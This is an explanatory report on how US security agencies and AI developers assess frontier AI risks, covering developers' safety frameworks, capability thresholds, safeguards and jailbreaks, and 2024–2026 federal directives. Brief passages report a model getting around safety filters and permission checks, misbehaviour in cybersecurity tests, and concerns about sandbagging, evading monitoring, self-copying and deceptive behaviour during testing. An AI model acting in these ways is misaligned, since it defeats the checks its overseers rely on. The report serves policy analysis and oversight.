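# How governments and AI developers rank the risks of advanced AI

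## Who assesses AI risk, and for what purpose

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied but objected, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had reacted to a minor bypass of Fable 5's protections, and that the bypass gave users nothing they could not already get from rival models.

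AI developers and government security agencies assess the risks of advanced AI for different reasons. Developers are the companies that train advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have to decide whether a model is fit to release and what restrictions to put on it. Security agencies have to protect their country against foreign states, terrorists and criminals. A new model matters to them because those adversaries might use or steal it, and because the agencies' own soldiers and analysts want it. Both groups concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

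Governments and AI developers also know different things. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government funded and helped to develop earlier technologies of similar importance, whereas private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. The government has intelligence on hostile groups, classified data on weapons and long experience of guarding secrets from other states. It cannot share some of this without exposing its sources. Anthropic complained in June that the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern behind it.

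### Developers and their terms

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. These frameworks began as voluntary documents. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading companies promised to manage severe risks and to be open with governments about how they do so. OpenAI's framework, which CSET takes as representative, covers cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself.

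The basic tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do in a dangerous domain. For example, testers might check whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to break in. A high score means little by itself, because anyone with a search engine may be able to get the same result. Assessors therefore want to know the uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available. Uplift is hard to measure, and the US government has no settled method. It published the first draft of its guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, and is taking comments until 22 February.

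Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing or stealing a model. Some are built into the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, including limits on who gets access, monitoring of accounts, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block them when they become dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company thinks no developer can rule out either.

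Safeguards can make a large difference to a model's risk rating. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June order, are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Assessors will rate the two as equally dangerous unless they take the safeguards into account, which requires deciding how far to trust those safeguards.

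Loss of control means AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This can happen even if nobody misuses them.

### The government bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main point of contact for AI developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers voluntarily agree to let CAISI test their models, often before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. CAISI's remit is to lead the government's unclassified testing and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

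CAISI also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, tracks how American AI compares with that of rivals, and argues abroad against foreign rules that would burden American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick deliberately gave it the awkward combination of testing an industry and promoting it. When he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce published his complaint that censorship and regulation had come in "under the guise of national security". A year later his department took fairly drastic regulatory action itself. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter to Anthropic.

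CAISI's name has since changed again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some federal agencies still wrote "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This report keeps the name CAISI because it appears on most of the centre's work from 2025 and 2026.

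People who can test a language model seldom know what makes a nerve agent hard to produce, and many of those who do know work on secret programmes. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce exists to bring them together. CAISI chairs it. Its founding members in November 2024, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, which the government now also calls the Department of War, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency;
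- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, people from more than 10 agencies had taken part in the taskforce, which covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

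The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026, its director has also had a power no other assessor has, to decide which AI models are "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to such a model, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement of it, and the agency need not tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, pointed out that this authority belongs to an official under the Secretary of War, though one might have expected it to go to a civilian standards body. The firm's lawyers expect the NSA to run the assessments as classified intelligence work, without public rulemaking. In August, a top official said the agency wants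 access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The NSA's AI Security Center treats AI developers as possible victims. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), it is one of the channels the government uses to offer them threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with vetting staff. One aim is to stop hostile distillation, in which a rival copies much of a better model's ability by training its own model on the better model's outputs.

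The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs. It sees a model that finds software flaws as both a danger and a defensive tool it would like to distribute. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

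The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and the NSA must consult him before it decides that a model is covered. His influence over testing may soon grow, because in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to him and to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office. The news site The Information first reported the plan, and Reuters relayed it in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

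Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a risk that developers cannot assess alone, because the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. The Energy Department's laboratories have that knowledge. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US arsenal, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The laboratories have also worked with CAISI on chemical and biological evaluations that use classified data.

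Under NSPM-11, the intelligence agencies collect and analyse information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, which makes them the main source on what China's developers and armed forces can do. They have also had a role in domestic policy since October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new federal AI task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, ABC News, 2026).

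Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the closest foreign counterpart to CAISI. It is a government research body that tests American models with their developers' permission and has no power to block a release. Before Fable 5 launched, UK AISI, the US government and several private firms together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak.

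### The sequence of events

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **October 2024:** Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on AI in national security.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
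- **June 2025:** Lutnick turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which treats AI as a race, chiefly with China.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within five months of each other, and the American one also changed its focus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as getting models to act on human values, towards AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. It treats the June 2026 order as largely a continuation of existing policy, because cooperation with the government stays voluntary. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees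 a change of direction, because an administration that had spent 2025 removing restraints on developers now wanted to examine their models before release. Klare's reading fits that month's events better, since the government forced a model off the market ten days after signing the order, which had ruled out compulsory licensing.

### Reasoning from threats and reasoning from capabilities

Security agencies usually start by considering an adversary. Homeland security planners have long divided risk into three parts: threat (an actor with the ability and intent to do harm), vulnerability (a weakness the actor can exploit), and consequence (the damage if the attack succeeds). In the simplest version, they multiply the three, so a very destructive weapon that nobody wants to use gets a low risk score.

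Developers usually start by assessing what a model can do, whoever is using it. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can know very little about the intentions of any one of them. It also has to decide on safeguards before release, when there is no record of misuse to guide it.

A hypothetical case shows where the two differ. Suppose someone discovers a jailbreak that makes a model search for flaws in the control software of water utilities. A government analyst estimates a 10 per cent chance that a hostile group attacks a utility this year, a 20 per cent chance that the attack succeeds, and $500 million in damage if it does. The expected loss without the jailbreak is 0.10 × 0.20 × $500 million, or $10 million. If the jailbroken model raises the attackers' chance of success to 25 per cent, the expected loss rises to $12.5 million, an increase of $2.5 million. The analyst then learns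 from an intercepted message that one group has already chosen its target, and raises the chance of an attack to 50 per cent. The jailbreak now adds $12.5 million to the expected loss, five times as much as before, although the model has not changed.

The developer looks at the increase from 20 to 25 per cent and tries the same task on other models. If a model that anyone can download also gets attackers to 25 per cent, the uplift is zero, and withdrawing the jailbroken model leaves the utility just as exposed. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, reporting that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit that Fable 5 had produced. The argument is good as long as attackers would switch to another model. An agency that knows its suspects rely on the jailbroken model has a reason to cut them off anyway, and may be unable to tell the developer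 why.

Loss of control fits badly into the agencies' scheme, which requires an adversary with intentions. An analyst can treat the AI system itself as the adversary, but then has to estimate a machine's intentions without the help of intercepted messages. Developers test for loss of control as they do for other risks, for example by checking whether a model can evade monitoring or copy itself to another computer. CSET suggests that Homeland Security should prepare for loss-of-control emergencies, mainly because it already coordinates the response to disasters that spread from one industry to another.

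Governments and developers each use some of the other's method. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is based on capability, regardless of who might use the model. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on how easily an attacker could find the technique and turn it into a working attack, which is similar to the questions threat analysts ask.

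## How AI developers decide which risks are severe

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer chooses a few kinds of harm, usually called risk domains, and sets one or more capability thresholds for each, which are defined levels of dangerous ability. It then tests its new models, and a model that reaches a threshold needs the stronger safeguards set for that threshold before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

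Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all follow this template, but they fill it in differently. Anthropic has revised its framework four times since rewriting it in February 2026, most recently on 8 July. Google DeepMind's latest version dates from April 2026. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 version, which it applied to its GPT-6 Astra model more than a year later.

### Which harms count

OpenAI has the most explicit test for adding a capability to its list of risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement pass the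 test. A model that only made existing kinds of fraud cheaper would probably fail because the harm wouldn't be new, no matter how many people lost their savings.

OpenAI has a second list below these, called "research categories", for which it is still working out threat models and tests. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves and spread, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

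OpenAI removed persuasion from the main list of risks in its safety framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and that it could deal with the problem by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to OpenAI's earlier threshold, which described a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. Such a model would surely pose a severe and new risk, but the case that persuasion can be measured is weaker. When Anthropic tested a model's ability to run influence campaigns in September 2026, the score fell in the range of concern, but the company called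 the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company uses the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" rather than a checklist. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking ability is one of the main reasons Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions. Its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the 2025 policy also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

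Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out what capabilities the model would need to do so. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this analysis to set "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for manipulation, which applies to models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

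| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Main list | Critical levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category | Critical levels |
| Cyberattack | No threshold; tested separately | Main list | Critical levels |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Main list | Critical levels |
| Manipulation | No threshold in this policy | Outside the framework | Critical level |
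| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developer did not intend) | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Parts of it are research categories | Merged with AI research in April 2026 |

All three frameworks leave out the harms that users are most likely to encounter. Anthropic tests its models on child safety, self-harm and political bias, but no threshold in its policy depends on the results. The frameworks also barely cover rivalry between states, a major concern for governments. Anthropic's closest concern is that automated research could upset the global balance of power.

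### Where developers set the thresholds

A model reaches Anthropic's first weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons whose consequences could be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only a few hundred.

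For CB-2, Anthropic measures the uplift against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline prevents the measured uplift from staying near zero while weapons become steadily easier to build, which could happen if developers compared each new model with their rivals' current products.

OpenAI has two levels in each domain. A model at the High level "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new pathways, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

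Google DeepMind had only critical capability levels until April 2026, when it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found the new section on governance thin and said the company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. A model meets Anthropic's definition if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation rather than more staff or computers.

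Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of each unit. Effective computing power then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year, and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years into one, so it would have to grow about 81-fold in twelve months. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less growth than that.

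The July 2026 revision narrowed the definition. If AI tools kept progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend gives no particular reason to expect an acceleration. That is a defensible reading of a rule meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without crossing the threshold.

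On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled his section on the assessment "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The policy supports Zinner's reading, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

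### From test results to release

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, like the two models in the June order, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 200 pages dated 1 September, describes the pre-release tests, most of which Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to find out what the underlying model could do, and Fable 5.1 to find out what an ordinary user could get from it.

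- **Biological and chemical weapons:** Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this view with some uncertainty. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.
- **Automated research:** The model remained well below the company's human researchers, and its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. METR's outside tests agreed. Anthropic rated the risk as low.
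- **Misalignment:** Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Monitoring inside the company had also caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters and permission checks, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses monitored.
- **Cyberattack:** The model was the strongest Anthropic had released. The company set Fable 5.1's filters with a wider safety margin, knowing that they would block some harmless work, but let all users search source code for flaws.

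The cyber results had the clearest effect on what the public could do with the model, even though the policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. The developer released the model despite the higher misalignment rating.

A test score cannot prove that a model is aligned, because a deceptive model might behave well while being tested. Anthropic therefore has to argue that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that their known misalignment should do little harm. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the case in such a report is good enough. If the case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose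 the board, must also approve it.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached a higher threshold, Critical cyber capability, the first of its models to do so. The company had announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could no longer rule out this level of capability in the unfinished model. Astra later scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

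OpenAI released Astra anyway, with more protection. The company's *Safety overview* describes stricter isolation of the model during development and encryption of its saved copies. At launch, users could use Astra to review code for security flaws but not to write exploits. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first and planned to extend them to customers in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Even the framework's highest threshold therefore only requires better safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are good enough.

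### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who oversees the process.

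The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Seven of the twelve companies got zero for internal audit, and most scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks nobody had yet thought of.

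Every company scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Companies in mature industries express this as the probability of a given degree of harm, for example no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. AI developers mostly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead. OpenAI puts figures on the harm but not on the probability. The homeland security analyst in the earlier example could at least say that a jailbreak added $2.5 million to the expected loss. When Anthropic moved Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low" risk, nobody outside the company could tell how much the risk had increased, or how much more risk would have stopped the release.

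Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promised, which may differ from what they do, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from decades of failure data, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a probability. A developer can still decide how much risk it would accept without that record, and it could publish this limit now while admitting that its estimates are rough. The grades also describe the frameworks of 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, which scored highest.

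### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed some leeway if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, but the company still had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy on 24 February.

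The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. If a model can help a team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that all developers have security that can keep out even well-resourced attackers, roughly level 4 of the five defined by the research institute RAND, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

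Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving a model that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. It also remains free to pause whenever it likes, and in November its chief executive announced a delay to its next large training run (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part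 2*).

The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited the February decision. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their risks against their competitors'. OpenAI's framework has had a similar provision since April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

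Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might achieve little if nobody followed. But under the old promise, employees, customers and governments knew in advance what would make the company stop, and they could object if it carried on. A promise to "strongly consider" pausing gives them little basis to object.

### State laws and outside assessors

Some of these promises now have legal force. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

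New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will require them to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

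A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to keep them vague. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It has put its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Developers have also begun to give assessors internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Under the terms in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is an example of this arrangement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding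 depended significantly on the missing information.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

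Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic's leadership, its board or the Trust decides whether the public version leaves out that much. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of all or part of any other report, though that review may be private. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They can publish their criticisms, including criticism of how the company treated them, but not confidential details such as a model's size, cost or design.

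## How US national security policy ranks AI risks

The US government does not rank AI risks in any one document. Readers have to infer its priorities from two national security memoranda, an executive order and an action plan, which two presidents issued between October 2024 and June 2026.

Four signs help show how highly a policy document ranks a risk: whether it names the risk, who has to act on it, by what date, and with what legal force. Naming a risk is weak evidence, because governments name many risks that they do little about. A responsible official and a deadline are better evidence, though a short deadline may only mean that the work is easy. The memoranda and the executive order bind federal agencies, within existing laws and budgets. They do not by themselves oblige private companies to do anything, and a later president can cancel them. The action plan has less legal force because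 it consists of recommendations.

### NSM-25: the longest list of dangers

President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if developers cooperated. The testers had to find out whether a model could:

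- help with cyberattacks;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development of other models with these abilities.

The last two come close to what developers call loss of control and automated AI research.

Other agencies had to build classified tests. The NSA had 120 days to build them for cyberattack, and the Energy Department had 120 days to build them for nuclear and radiological weapons. Once the Energy Department received a model, it had 30 days to finish a first evaluation, which could include versions of the model modified to perform better. For chemical and biological weapons, agencies had 210 days just to write a roadmap for future classified tests. The slower schedule probably reflects difficulty more than low priority. The NSA and the nuclear laboratories already had suitable staff and secure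 buildings, whereas the agencies writing the roadmap also had to work out how to prevent the biological tests from being mistaken for a weapons programme.

Harms to individuals got weaker treatment. Voluntary testing was to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression only "as appropriate", and the institute had to write guidance on the misuse of models to harass or impersonate people.

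Biden was stricter about the government's own use of AI. NSM-25 lists nine risks from such use, including accidental deaths, biased surveillance, leaks of classified training data, and operators who trust AI too much. Agencies had to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect safety, rights or national security. The practices included testing, human oversight and continued monitoring, though agencies could waive them for critical missions. A companion framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

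The memorandum treated developers as voluntary partners and as targets for foreign spies. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it would tell the developer and might recommend a remedy, but it could not stop the release. Intelligence officials had 180 days to identify where foreign states could disrupt the AI supply chain. Biden also made it a national security priority to let skilled foreigners work in the American AI industry, but less than two years later the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its newest models.

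Biden left office before any of the testing deadlines arrived. On his first day in office, Trump rescinded the executive order that NSM-25 was based on, but he left the memorandum in place until June 2026.

### The AI Action Plan: risk as an obstacle in a race

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most of its recommendations aim to win that race by removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. Many of them name a lead agency, but hardly any have a deadline.

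The plan addresses dangerous capabilities near the end. It recommends that CAISI and other agencies test frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Its reason is that American models are the most advanced, so their capabilities show what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing American models is partly a way to gather intelligence about adversaries, and it gives advance warning only while the US leads. The plan also recommends that CAISI examine adversaries' models for backdoors.

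The toughest proposal on biological weapons applies to research institutions that receive federal money, not to AI developers. These institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on their assurances. An attacker who got good instructions from a model would still need the physical material.

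The White House also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood", and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The plan presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, where lives depend on predictable behaviour, whereas a developer might treat it as a reason to worry about misalignment. The plan recommends a research programme on understanding and controlling models. It treats some social harms as distractions, and directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

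In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the section on national security testing first, but noted that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. The next major order addressed only one of the dangers the plan listed.

### Executive Order 14409: a threshold for hacking alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of military and civilian government networks and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The order also required the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

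The threshold is based only on cyber capability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

Klare links this emphasis to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding flaws in existing software. Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to it. Experts then realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or soon would, which made defence more urgent. That explains why much of the order is about repairing American systems, which helps regardless of who attacks or which AI model they use.

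The order also changed which agencies lead the work on frontier models. Under NSM-25, the Commerce Department was the main contact for developers and led the unclassified tests. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA now lead, and they only have to consult Commerce.

Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it also does not change the government's other legal powers, as Anthropic found ten days later.

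The Congressional Research Service identified several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The sensitive details that agencies collect about models could also attract attackers. Funding was also uncertain because the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse. The administration still preferred voluntary methods. When the White House presented its "super intelligence" order and an accord with industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

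### NSPM-11: AI the armed forces can depend on

NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, rescinds NSM-25 along with its associated guidance. The White House built the new memorandum on four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** Agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** They should adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build their own where no commercial product is suitable.
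- **Assurance:** The AI they use must work dependably, and no company or adversary may be able to disable it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability:** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for the lawful use of AI. They may not use it for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The Defense Department had 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Other officials had the same time to write a policy on AI in national security systems. Faster purchasing, help for developers in preventing theft, and standard test methods were due within 120 days, by 3 October.

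Of the four documents, only this memorandum sets a penalty for companies. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the four pillars, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the pillars will become contract requirements. The government can therefore impose rules on its suppliers that it cannot impose on developers with no government business.

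Neither June directive mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, which may cover them, and the Action Plan's recommendation to test for them still stands. But NSM-25's public orders to test for these dangers, each with a responsible agency and a deadline, are no longer in force.

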